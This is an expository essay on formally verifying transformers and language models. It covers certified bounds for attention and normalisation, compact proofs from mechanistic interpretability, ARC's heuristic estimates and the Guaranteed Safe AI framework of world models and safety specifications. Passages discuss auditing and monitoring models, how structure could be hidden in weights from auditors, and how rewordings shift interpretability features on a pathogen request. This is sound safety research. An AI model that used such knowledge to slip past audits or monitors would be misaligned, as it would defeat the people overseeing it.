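Huang and colleagues tested the newer method on sentiment classifiers with one to three attention layers, four attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) and hidden sizes of 256 and 512. They measured how far they could move the embedding of one word and still certify the label. The newer method raised the average certified distance from 0.1300 to 0.1415, or about 9 per cent, for the three-layer model trained on Yelp reviews, and by 3 per cent for the three-layer model trained on film reviews. A single query took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the older method. They did not try larger pre-trained models, citing the limits of current techniques and of their graphics cards.

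Liu and colleagues tested models with up to six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language encoder. Across 1,400 verification tasks, their improvement grew with depth. It was slight for one-layer models, but in the best cases the certified distance was 3.6 times as large as before for six-layer models and about 2.7 times as large for TinyBERT. Huang and colleagues report averages, so the two papers do not conflict. The results suggest that the older bounds lost more precision as models got deeper, and that part of the remedy had been available in an appendix since 2020. This is evidence that the field had not yet pushed its methods for transformers as far as they would go.

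Softmax is awkward for a different reason. Raising one token's score lowers the weight of every other token, so a verifier cannot treat the weights separately. If there are two tokens and each score can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the weight on either token can range from about 0.12, when its score is −1 and the other's is 1, to about 0.88, when the scores are reversed. A fairly small uncertainty in the scores therefore means the verifier can establish almost nothing about which token the model attends to.

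Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found the best possible bound for this step. Suppose a verifier has an interval $[\ell_j, u_j]$ for each of $K$ scores and must minimize $\sum_j c_j a_j$, where the coefficient $c_j$ measures how much token $j$ matters to the final answer. They proved that the minimum always occurs with every score at one end of its interval, which leaves $2^K$ combinations. They also proved that, at the minimum, the scores with the smallest coefficients take their upper ends and the rest take their lower ends. Once the tokens are sorted by coefficient, the verifier therefore has to check only $K + 1$ candidates, one for each possible dividing line between the two groups.

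The result is exact, so no sound method that starts from separate score intervals can do better. That makes it a good test of whether softmax itself stops verifiers. The two researchers generated 600 artificial attention problems for each of several lengths and tried to prove that a margin stays positive. The last column below gives the average of the smallest margins that attacks found, calculated from the certified bound and the gap that the researchers report.

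| Tokens | Certified with the exact bound | Average certified lower bound | Average margin under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.0% | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 5.3% | −0.34 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.7% | −0.43 | 0.09 |
| 32 | 0% | −0.47 | 0.07 |
| 128 | 0% | −0.53 | 0.01 |

Certification collapses at 32 tokens, which is shorter than most prompts. The table overstates the failure, though, because longer problems are also more fragile. At 128 tokens the average margin under attack is barely above zero, so even a perfect verifier could have proved little in many cases. Looseness grows more modestly, with the gap between the last two columns widening from 0.46 to 0.54.

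On images, the benefit of the exact bound depends on the task. For small attention models that tell the digit 0 from the digit 1, it raised the share of certified images from 20.3 to 77.8 per cent with 16 tokens, and from 46.5 to 92.5 per cent with 49 tokens, so longer inputs do not always give worse results. When the models had to distinguish all ten digits under the same disturbance, the share rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent. Rezazadeh and Davoodi attribute the remaining gap to information that the verifier discards before softmax. It treats the scores as independent although they all come from the same input, and it combines worst cases that no single input could produce together. Their models have only one attention block.

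Layer normalisation is the other troublesome part. It rescales a list of numbers by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, which keeps activations at a steady size as they pass through many layers. Division is dangerous for a verifier, because the divisor might be close to zero. Take two numbers, $x_1$ in $[0, 2]$ and $x_2$ in $[-2, 0]$, and write $t = (x_1 - x_2)/2$. The first output is

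$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + 10^{-5}}},$$

where the small constant prevents division by zero. This is always below 1. A verifier that bounds the top and the bottom separately finds that the top can be as large as 2 and the bottom as small as 0.003, and concludes that the output may be as large as 632. The two extremes cannot happen together, since $t$ appears in both, but the verifier has lost track of that.

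The missing fact can be supplied, because normalising a list of $n$ numbers never gives an output above $\sqrt{n-1}$. This cap keeps the bound from exploding but doesn't make it tight. Researchers often avoid the difficulty by changing the model. Liu and colleagues trained their standard transformers with a normalisation that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so their six-layer results are about models that are easier to verify than an ordinary transformer of the same depth.

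One could go further and train language models to be verifiable. A common idea is to enforce a Lipschitz bound, which guarantees that the output moves at most $K$ times as far as the input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* raises three objections. The guarantee concerns distances between embeddings, which do not match differences between strings. The constants multiply from layer to layer, so a limit of 2 per layer becomes more than 4 billion after 32 layers. And a tight limit forces attention to spread its weight evenly, but many tasks require it to focus sharply on one token. The last objection is the most serious for anyone hoping to verify capable models, because it means the guarantee makes a model less capable.

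### The number of prompts

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens, or about one sentence each, which is too many for any computer to list.

A verifier that can only query the model would still have to try every possible prompt. If it skipped one and reported a property as proved, it would also wrongly report that property as proved for a model that gives the same answers to every other prompt but violates the property on the skipped one.

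The argument fails once the verifier can read the weights, because the two models in it would have different weights. A very simple model might score a prompt by adding up one fixed number per token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible 20-token prompts, but the highest score is just 20 times the largest of those numbers, which can be found in one pass through the list of 100,000. A transformer's score cannot be split up this way, because attention makes each token's contribution depend on the tokens around it.

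*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* gives regular languages, which are sets of strings that a simple pattern can define, as an example of prompt sets with a compact description. The pattern "this sentence followed by any eight digits" covers 100 million inputs. Similarly, if each of 20 positions in a sentence can hold any of five synonyms, a list of 100 words describes about 95 trillion sentences. A verifier can draw a box around the five embeddings at each position and propagate all 20 boxes through the network in one pass.

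*A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) presents ARC-Tran, a more flexible verifier that lets users write a program to specify the set of altered texts it checks. Decoder-only transformers, the kind used in chatbots, are difficult to verify this way because each token's state depends on all the earlier tokens. ARC-Tran gets round this by rewriting attention as a recurrent network, though the equivalence is for a one-layer model.

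Even the set of all 20-token prompts can be described briefly as any token at any position. A verifier could draw one box around the embeddings of the entire vocabulary, use it at each of the 20 positions, and compute a sound bound on the model's output for all $10^{100}$ prompts. The computation would finish, but the bound would almost certainly be worthless, because the box is enormous and every layer would make it larger. For a verifier with access to the weights, the size of the prompt space is therefore mostly another source of loose bounds.

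### Memory and rounding

Verifying a large network takes more memory than running it, because the verifier has to store the coefficients of all its linear bounds as well as the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested how large a network they could handle with two graphics cards, each with 48 gigabytes of memory. Their widest network has 4,096 inputs, a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, and more than a billion weights. One card could compute linear bounds for 2,048 inputs at once, using 26.8 gigabytes at its peak. Splitting the calculation between both cards reduced the peak to 13.5 gigabytes each.

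That splitting method forced them back to intervals in deeper networks. Their alternative splits only the storage. Each card holds part of every weight matrix, and the cards assemble a full matrix just before a layer uses it and discard it afterwards. The bounds were identical to the last bit, and peak memory on wide networks fell by 34 to 39 per cent. The change took about 100 lines of code.

Neither method helps much with branch and bound, because the weights take up very little of the memory it uses. On a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the search used about 1.5 gigabytes, nearly all of it for adjustable slopes, which the verifier keeps for each neuron in each case it is examining. A vision transformer with only 0.3 megabytes of weights needed about a gigabyte. At that rate, a search on a large language model that examined as many cases at once would need far more memory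 than any existing computer has. But the search can use less memory by examining fewer cases at once. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin examined 512 cases at a time instead of 4,096, peak memory dropped to about a seventh. This makes the search slower, though a company with thousands of graphics cards can make up the time more easily than two researchers with two cards.

Verifying a large model therefore takes a lot of memory, but that does not make it impossible. The billion-weight network is evidence that size alone does not stop the tools from working. The evidence is limited, because the network is extremely shallow and the experiment measured memory, not whether the bounds were tight enough to prove anything interesting.

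Rounding is a subtler problem. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. Graphics cards may add numbers in different orders, but many verifiers assume the network uses exact real numbers. Hatfield-Dodds argued that conclusions based on this assumption will be "completely irrelevant".

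The organisers of the 2026 competition ran into the problem when they checked counterexamples. In earlier years they had allowed small violations of the specification to make up for rounding. Ladner and colleagues explain that this was a mistake because one tool could prove the original property while another found a counterexample to the loosened version, and both answers would count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers reran it on a fixed version of the software. If the output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earned full points, but the organisers would not use that answer to penalise a tool that had reported a proof. They admit that this version of the software rounds too, so a borderline verdict could still change on another machine.

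This gap in the trusted base affects small networks as well as large ones, but it can be partly repaired. PyRAT's developers, for example, say that their tool allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. If a proof shows that one score exceeds another by at least 0.5, and rounding can shift the scores by no more than 0.001, the conclusion still holds. "Completely irrelevant" is therefore too strong for properties that hold by a wide margin. For a deep language model, however, somebody would also have to prove the limit on rounding errors, and the bounds on those errors would loosen through the layers just as the bounds on other uncertainties do.

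### What supports Hatfield-Dodds's claim

Loose bounds support his claim best of the four explanations. Worst-case hardness applies equally to networks that engineers verify routinely. The number of prompts is an obstacle only for a verifier that ignores the weights, and his claim is about reasoning from them. More money would largely solve the memory problem. Rounding supports his claim up to a point, but it is hard to control in a deep model because the bounds are loose.

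His claim about deep transformers accurately describes what verifiers can do in 2026. The newest bounds for attention have been computed for models of up to six layers, with the usual normalisation removed and one word of a review allowed to change. None of these papers reports a useful bound for a complete model that generates text, let alone one with billions of parameters. His choice of parameter count as the measure is less convincing, because depth, attention and the size of the input set matter more. A shallow network with a billion weights has been verified using two graphics cards, while a third of the competition's questions about tiny vision transformers remain unresolved.

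This evidence does not show that the problem is "completely intractable". Bounds can be loose because of the method as well as the network, and in the fold example a better choice of line replaced a bound of 2,047 with the exact answer. The 2026 work on attention also found substantial gains in places where few people had looked. None of this shows that bounds will ever stay tight through dozens of layers, and the small average gains reported by Huang and colleagues are a reason for doubt. Turning away from language models was therefore a reasonable bet that the research would be difficult, but it did not follow from a theorem. A certificate covering a useful set of rewordings for the whole of GPT-2 would be strong evidence that the bet was too pessimistic.

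## Proofs built from knowledge of how a small transformer works

Anyone who recognises that the two-neuron network from the first section computes the absolute value can prove its bound in one line, without splitting into cases. The most serious reply to Hatfield-Dodds builds on shortcuts like this. Perhaps it is hard to prove things about large transformers because nobody can say how they work, and a good explanation of the mechanism would make the proofs short.

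*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* is the main test of this idea. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and six colleagues tried it on transformers small enough to run on every possible input, so they could measure exactly how far the accuracy guaranteed by each short proof fell below the model's true accuracy.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is trained to output the largest. It has one attention layer with a single head, and about 8,300 parameters. It has no normalisation and no multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention in a language model. The team trained 151 such models from different random starting points, and on average they answered correctly on 99.92 per cent of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

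The researchers then analysed the internals of one model and found a simple algorithm. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by one. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, and the head copies whatever it attends to. Given 50, 49, 49 and 49, an idealised version of this algorithm puts 53 per cent of its weight on the 50, so it outputs 50 by a narrow margin. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since deleting the part of the score that depends on position did not lower accuracy. Measurements on the other 150 models fitted the same description.

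To turn the description into a proof, Gross and colleagues wrote programs that take a model's weights $\theta$ and return a number $C(\theta)$. For each program they proved that

$$C(\theta) \;\le\; \Pr_t\big[M_\theta(t) = \max t\big] \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where $M_\theta$ is the model and $t$ is a random input. Because this holds for all weights, a mistaken description cannot lead to a false certificate. It only makes $C$ return a low number. The length of the proof is roughly the work of running $C$.

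The simplest program runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs, which takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A much shorter one exploits the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Fix the largest number and the last number, ignore the order, and call the other two $a$ and $b$. Take the right answer's lead over some rival answer and multiply it by the softmax denominator, which is positive and so cannot change the sign. The result is a sum with a separate term for each number:

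$$m(a, b) = c + g(a) + g(b) = \tfrac12\big[c + 2g(a)\big] + \tfrac12\big[c + 2g(b)\big].$$

The two brackets are the scaled leads when both free places hold $a$ and when both hold $b$. If the model gets those two inputs right, it must also get the mixed input right, so the program checks only inputs with at most three distinct numbers. It needs about four million times fewer operations and still certifies 95.3 per cent accuracy.

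Shorter proofs use more of the mechanism. Since small numbers receive little attention, a program can treat all numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case for that group. It can also replace the table of attention scores with a simpler one that depends only on the size of the number attended to.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy certified |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
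| Check at most three distinct numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group the small numbers, without the adjustment below | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also approximate the attention scores cheaply | 2 million | 31.6% |

The adjustment is the best evidence in the paper that understanding helps, because it doubled the certified accuracy with the same models and about the same amount of computation. Suppose one part of a score contributes $-y$ and another contributes $y$ plus a small wobble, with $y$ between −10 and 10. The total is just the wobble, but a program that minimises the parts separately gets about −20, because it uses $y = 10$ in the first and $y = -10$ in the second. Somebody who knows that the second part depends mainly on $y$ can move its average into the first part before minimising, which removes the error of about 20.

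### Noise that no explanation covers

Even so, the two-million-operation proofs guarantee an accuracy about 30 percentage points or more below the actual accuracy of models that make almost no mistakes. The simplified attention table captures a pattern about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the remainder is not zero, and a proof has to allow for the largest error it could cause. The bounds tended to be tighter at the same proof length when the main pattern was more dominant.

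The problem gets worse when errors from several components combine. The attention table is a product of weight matrices. When the team simplified each matrix separately, every error was small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the accuracy bound trivial. For example, if we add 10,000 errors of 0.01 with random signs, the total is usually around 1 in magnitude, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it can rule out that all the signs are the same. Multiplying out the matrices would show the errors cancelling, but the researchers wanted to avoid that computation.

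Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors cancel. If so, better interpretability would only partly help, because someone could understand the algorithm perfectly and still have no short argument about the noise around it.

### From toy tasks to language models

The 2024 strategies also required manual work for each task. Later research on toy tasks supports the link between understanding and proof. Wu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that learn group operations, a generalisation of arithmetic, and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), which describes that result, tries to automate the manual work for language models.

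A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that one list of active features has to rebuild the model's internal numbers at many layers at once. This makes it possible to follow the error through the network. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be a bound on the distance between the model's real state at layer $l$ and the rebuilt one. If the layer stretches distances by a factor of at most $K_l$, then we can take

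$$\varepsilon_l = K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \tau_l,$$

where $\tau_l$ bounds the new error that arises at that layer. With $K_l = 2$ and $\tau_l = 0.1$ throughout, and no error at the start, the bound is 1.5 after four layers and about 410 after twelve.

The experiments used TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, about 4,000 times as many as the models of 2024. The method gave a useful bound within a single MLP layer, but not on the performance of the whole model. Much of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron, because applying ReLU to a sum generally gives a different result from summing the ReLUs. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty that concentrates each neuron's input on one feature. In a middle layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of what the full reconstruction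 achieved, compared with 10 per cent for an ordinary crosscoder. So people can train an explanation to be easier to reason about, but the noise problem remains in a real language model.

Such explanations may also fail when sentences are reworded. Ladner and Althoff, whose certificates for GPT-2's autoencoders came up earlier, used rewording to attack autoencoders and similar tools for five families of open models. In the worst layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym left roughly eight or nine of the 20 strongest features in place, and a full paraphrase left about two. Gemma 2's autoencoders did better, keeping about 15 after one synonym. In one example, the features for a request about culturing a pathogen changed to ones about workplace culture. The explanation is not always the cause, since GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction for 21 per cent of the one-word rewordings.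 Either way, an explanation that fails under rewording cannot support a tight bound over a large set of sentences.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* certifies three properties over a small set around one input: which tokens remain among the most attended, how much weight a chosen group receives, and how widely the attention spreads. Its sets preserve the exact constraint that attention weights add up to 1, which is lost when each weight is given a separate range. These certificates do describe the model's mechanism, but because they hold only near one sentence, they are much weaker than the 2024 bounds, which cover every input the toy models can receive.

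### Training models that are easier to verify

Developers could instead train the model to leave less noise to account for. Ladner and Althoff suggest retraining blocks of a language model until their certified sets fit together. So far they have retrained only the autoencoder, so GPT-2 is unchanged and has lost no capability. The retraining tightened the bound and cut the autoencoder's active features by 81 per cent, to about 14 on average.

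Retraining the model itself would probably make it less capable. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* cites experiments in which Lipschitz bounds lowered a network's accuracy and certified only very small changes to the input. These results are discouraging, though they do not establish how much capability a language model would lose. Another approach is to make most of a transformer's weights zero, so that few connections remain to explain. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) report interpretable circuits in such models, but Ladner and Althoff, who cite them, say that tracing circuits directly in a model does not yet scale to frontier systems, and list tight bounds without a loss of capability as an open problem.

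### Replacing the network with something simpler

Some researchers would rather convert the network into an object that already has good proof tools. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* chooses a weighted automaton, a machine that holds a list of $r$ numbers and multiplies it by a fixed matrix for each symbol it reads:

$$f(w_1 \dots w_n) = \lambda^{\top} M_{w_1} \cdots M_{w_n}\, \mu.$$

Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing, shrinking and checking such machines.

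The conversion starts by computing attention one token at a time. Let $s_i$ and $v_i$ be the score and value of token $i$, $Z_i$ the running total of the exponentiated scores, and $o_i$ the average so far. Then

$$Z_i = Z_{i-1} + e^{s_i}, \qquad o_i = \frac{Z_{i-1}\,o_{i-1} + e^{s_i} v_i}{Z_i}.$$

This gives the attention output exactly. The published version mistakenly divides by the total once more at the end, but this is easy to fix. However, the scores depend on the last token, so a machine that reads from left to right needs separate running totals for each possible last token.

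The next step is to fill in a table whose entry for prefix $p$ and suffix $s$ is $f(ps)$, the model's output on the two joined together. If the table has rank $r$, a weighted automaton with $r$ states reproduces the model. But even very simple attention can produce a table of infinite rank. A head that weighs all tokens equally can compute the share of a's in a string. For $i$ a's followed by $j$ b's, that share is $i/(i+j)$, and no finite weighted automaton computes this for every $i$ and $j$. The automaton is therefore an approximation for strings up to a chosen length.

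The table is also enormous. With GPT-2's vocabulary and at most two tokens in each prefix and suffix, it would have more than $6 \times 10^{18}$ entries. Even for the four-number task it would have 17.3 million, slightly more than the number of inputs in the brute-force proof. The two numbers are close because filling in the table also means running the model on string after string, which gives up the advantage of having the weights.

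The construction also covers only a single attention layer, with no MLP, normalisation or information about position. Its inventors say that its exponential complexity kept them from implementing and testing the method on real transformers. Their paper makes an interesting mathematical connection but adds no evidence that anyone can verify a language model this way.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would extract ordinary code instead. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes how he and Ziming Liu trained a recurrent network to add binary numbers. An automated tool extracted the algorithm the network had learned and wrote it as a Python program. The researchers then translated the program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that it adds any two numbers correctly.

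School addition shows why such a proof can be short. Let $A_i$ and $B_i$ be the numbers formed by the last $i$ binary digits of the two inputs, $S_i$ the output so far and $c_i$ the carry. At every step

$$S_i + 2^i c_i = A_i + B_i.$$

This is true at the start, when everything is zero, and adding one more pair of digits keeps it true, so it holds for numbers of any length. No bounds loosen from one step to the next, because the argument uses exact arithmetic on code with a simple loop.

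The theorem is about the Python program, so the network might still fail on some long number that the program adds correctly. That would not matter if engineers ran the program and discarded the network, as Tegmark proposes, but the program would then have to do everything people wanted the network to do. Addition requires remembering only one carry at a time, and Tegmark calls it a toy example. He expects that most of the trillion or so parameters in a large language model store facts, leaving a small algorithmic part to prove things about. His evidence is that his group found stored knowledge, including a map of the world, inside the language model Llama 2. That supports the claim about facts, but it doesn't show that the algorithms are small or that anybody can separate them from the facts.

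### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the 2024 work on compact proofs, now pursues a method that gives up worst-case reasoning. Its *heuristic arguments* treat quantities as independent until someone gives a reason they are not. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. It would take about $10^{18}$ runs to observe a catastrophe by sampling, but about three million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

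A proof that used only the three separate probabilities could show only that the catastrophe has a probability of at most $10^{-6}$, since the conditions might always occur together. The heuristic estimate is a trillion times lower, and if the conditions do always occur together, it is too low by that factor. With the 10,000 small errors, a proof likewise has to allow for a total error of 100, while a heuristic argument would expect about 1.

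ARC wants to derive its estimates from a model's structure, without ever assuming that unseen inputs resemble the seen ones. The two-neuron network shows how this can work. If $x$ follows a standard normal distribution, each neuron's output averages 0.40, so $y$ averages 0.80. Each output has a variance of 0.34. Because the neurons are never on together, their outputs have a covariance of −0.16, so the variance of $y$ is $0.34 + 0.34 - 2 \times 0.16 = 0.36$. It would be 0.68 if the outputs were independent. Averages, variances, covariances and their higher-order counterparts are called *cumulants*. ARC's algorithm computes each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, without running the network on any input.

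ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the latest results, from May 2026. The networks have four hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 330,000 weights, all random, untrained. When estimating the average output, the algorithm sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. In some cases it also estimated, to within 30 per cent, probabilities a hundred times too small for sampling to measure with the same amount of computation. It often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had optimised the code for the hardware.

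The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), proves bounds on the average error of its estimates over random choices of weights. These bounds do not certify any individual network, so the estimate for a particular network could still be far off.

Trained networks are harder because training can create relationships among many neurons at once that low-order cumulants don't capture. ARC hopes to give its estimator information about which relationships matter. In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where only the output weights were trained. An ARC researcher wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that, for the problem of finding structure and feeding it to the estimator, "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

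He also describes an obstacle that applies to every method in this section. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If structure could be hidden in a model's weights in this way, studying the finished model might be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to watch training as it happens, but that would be of little use to an outside auditor who receives only the weights.

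In *Returning to ARC*, written in the summer of 2026, ARC's executive director gives the group about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He puts the chance that explanations are practical to find at "less than 50-50".

Heuristic arguments are not a form of certification. ARC allows an explanation to be as large as the network, unreadable to people and impossible to check, and the resulting estimate is not guaranteed to hold on any specified set of inputs. ARC has therefore conceded the defenders' point about proof, but it still sees value in studying the internals. It expects the weights to reveal dangers too rare to appear in any sample, which is much of what critics wanted from verification.

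### Which obstacles return in larger models

Knowledge of the mechanism clearly helps with the number of inputs, since the proof that certified 95.3 per cent needed only a tiny fraction of the computation required to try them all. But that computation still grows with the cube of the vocabulary, which is 262,144 for the toy task's 64 numbers and about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ for GPT-2's vocabulary. The square of GPT-2's vocabulary is a manageable 2.5 billion, so the practical proofs for a real vocabulary would be those whose computation grows no faster than the square. On the toy task, those proofs certified about 70 per cent or less.

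Depth makes this worse, since each layer can amplify the unexplained error from earlier layers. The 2024 models had a single layer and none of the normalisation that causes verifiers so much trouble. Hatfield-Dodds's critics are right that opacity makes proofs longer than necessary. But the leftover noise loosens bounds much as ignorance of the mechanism does, and none of this work has shown how to control it through a whole language model.

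## Is there a statement about a language model worth proving?

The obstacles so far all make a proof hard to find. Faster computers, tighter bounds or better explanations might remove some of them. Even then, defenders of the field's choice could argue that nobody can write down a statement about a general-purpose language model that is both precise enough to prove and worth proving.

To test this argument on its own, we can ignore the limits of computing and imagine an oracle, a machine that takes a model's weights and any formal statement about them and instantly returns the right verdict, with a counterexample if the statement is false. Such an oracle is logically possible. A model with a maximum prompt length and finite-precision numbers has finitely many inputs, so an ordinary computer could in principle answer the same questions by trying every case, though this would take far longer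 than the universe has existed.

### Questions for an oracle

The oracle can answer questions about ACAS Xu because they can be stated formally. Property 3 forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and closing, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe how to translate this into an interval for each of the five measurements and a constraint on the output. "Directly ahead," for example, becomes a range of angles. An expert could dispute the range, but the oracle can work with any range. An engineer could also ask whether two aircraft ever collide if one of them follows the advice. That question becomes formal once somebody supplies equations for how aircraft move. The oracle can't determine whether real aircraft obey those equations, but engineers can check this with flight tests.

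To determine from a chatbot's weights whether it is honest, the oracle needs a formal definition of honesty. "Everything the model asserts is true" would require a formal test of truth for English sentences, which no one has. A weaker definition is that the model never asserts what it believes to be false. This requires a function from the numbers inside the model to the model's beliefs. A researcher could train a probe, a small classifier that reads those numbers, and use its output as the definition of belief. The oracle could then check whether any prompt leads the model to assert something the probe marks as disbelieved. But the result is only about honesty if the probe detects belief. If the probe has instead learned to detect whether a sentence sounds familiar, a proof would show only that the model never asserts sentences that sound unfamiliar.

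Harmlessness is harder still, because the harm happens outside the model. "You can take these two medicines together" may be good advice for one reader and fatal for another with weak kidneys. If both readers typed the same prompt, no condition on the model's inputs and outputs can distinguish the two cases.

The oracle would help people draft specifications. An engineer could submit a rough version, look at the counterexample, and decide whether the model or the rule is wrong. With Property 2 of ACAS Xu, the rule was wrong. But this catches only rules that are too strict, because if a rule is too weak, the oracle returns "proved" and gives no counterexample.

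### Guaranteed Safe AI

The best-known plan for getting from a model's outputs to their consequences comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The group includes Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Clark Barrett, who helped build Reluplex. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the simplest case, let $W(a)$ be the set of outcomes that the world model allows after output $a$, and let $S$ be the set of acceptable outcomes. The verifier must prove

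$$W(a) \subseteq S$$

for every output the system acts on. A probabilistic version requires the chance of an outcome outside $S$ to stay below a limit.

The world model is needed because, without one, a verifier can prove only relations between inputs and outputs, while people usually care about relations between inputs and outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard for chatbots, using the example of one that must never give "harmful" advice. A robust definition of harm would need a very detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the system "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract its beliefs. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about some cases. One could substitute something easier to measure, but a substitute that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against it, so the specification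 has to be most accurate for the most capable systems, which are also the hardest to specify.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the framework, names Hatfield-Dodds's talk and an essay by Andrew Dickson as the two most substantive critiques. Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used formal tools to show that the lander's software would not fail through its own bugs, but proved nothing about whether the rover would land safely on Mars. He adds that even with complete rules, somebody would have to measure the starting state of whatever the proof is about, such as a human body.

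Hatfield-Dodds made a related complaint in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argued that the framework has just "moved [the problem] around a bit", because the developer must now convince everyone that the world model matches the world. He would rather people worked directly on the threats, asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated this. They reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least writes them down where a regulator can challenge them. They add that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, then a plan that is provably safe according to the model is safe in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least

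$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n.$$

In a comment answering Dickson, Agustin Martinez Suñe likewise points out that the framework doesn't demand a failure rate of zero.

This answers the charge that the framework promises certainty, but not Hatfield-Dodds's complaint, because no proof supplies $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the guarantee for 1,000 steps is only 37 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent requires an $\varepsilon$ of about one in 100,000. Establishing that by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, requires some 300,000 independent steps on which the world model makes no mistake. For an aircraft, well-tested physics can replace much of that testing, but nobody has a comparable theory of how people respond to advice.

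The framework's world model lists everything a person might do, rather than predicting what they will do, and the verifier must show that the system is safe in every case. This works well for a self-driving car, which can keep its distance from a pedestrian who may step in any direction, but badly for a chatbot. Someone given a bread recipe might leave the oven on all night, so if $S$ excludes house fires, the verifier has to reject the recipe. Ruling out such behaviour requires a theory of what people actually do with what they read. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one commenter asked how anyone would produce a description of human psychology that is guaranteed to leave nothing out.

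Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest monitoring systems while they run. Another commenter on the post calls this an excellent idea, but adds that it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That seems unfair, because the guarantee depends on the world model being accurate, and monitoring is how an operator would notice that it isn't. Dalrymple and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that any AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. Such an AI would show that an accurate model can exist, but the model might exist only as billions of unreadable weights, which no regulator could audit.

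### The DNA synthesiser

A year earlier, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) had made a more ambitious proposal in *Provably safe systems*. They describe a terrorist group that uses advanced AI to design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. They want proof requirements to block such a plot at every stage. Chips would run only certified programs, drones would not fly without a proof, and DNA synthesis machines "would not operate without a proof of safety".

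A DNA order is a string over an alphabet of four letters, so the oracle could evaluate any formula about it. But proving an order safe would take a formula for "harms people", and nobody has one. Hatfield-Dodds said that the proposal would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. By his estimate, scientists don't know the function of about 40 per cent of human RNA, and the calculation would also involve quantum chemistry. Dickson notes that a leading 2022 simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because the answer also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe.

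Defenders of the proposal can reply that it doesn't have to start there. Tegmark and Omohundro write that there are many easier problems with clear specifications to solve before formalising "don't drive humanity extinct", such as proving that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. For DNA, the 2024 paper, which both men also co-wrote, describes machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. This can be stated formally as a requirement that the machine refuse every order containing a sequence from a given list. The proof would cover the machine and its software and would not need to model human biology.

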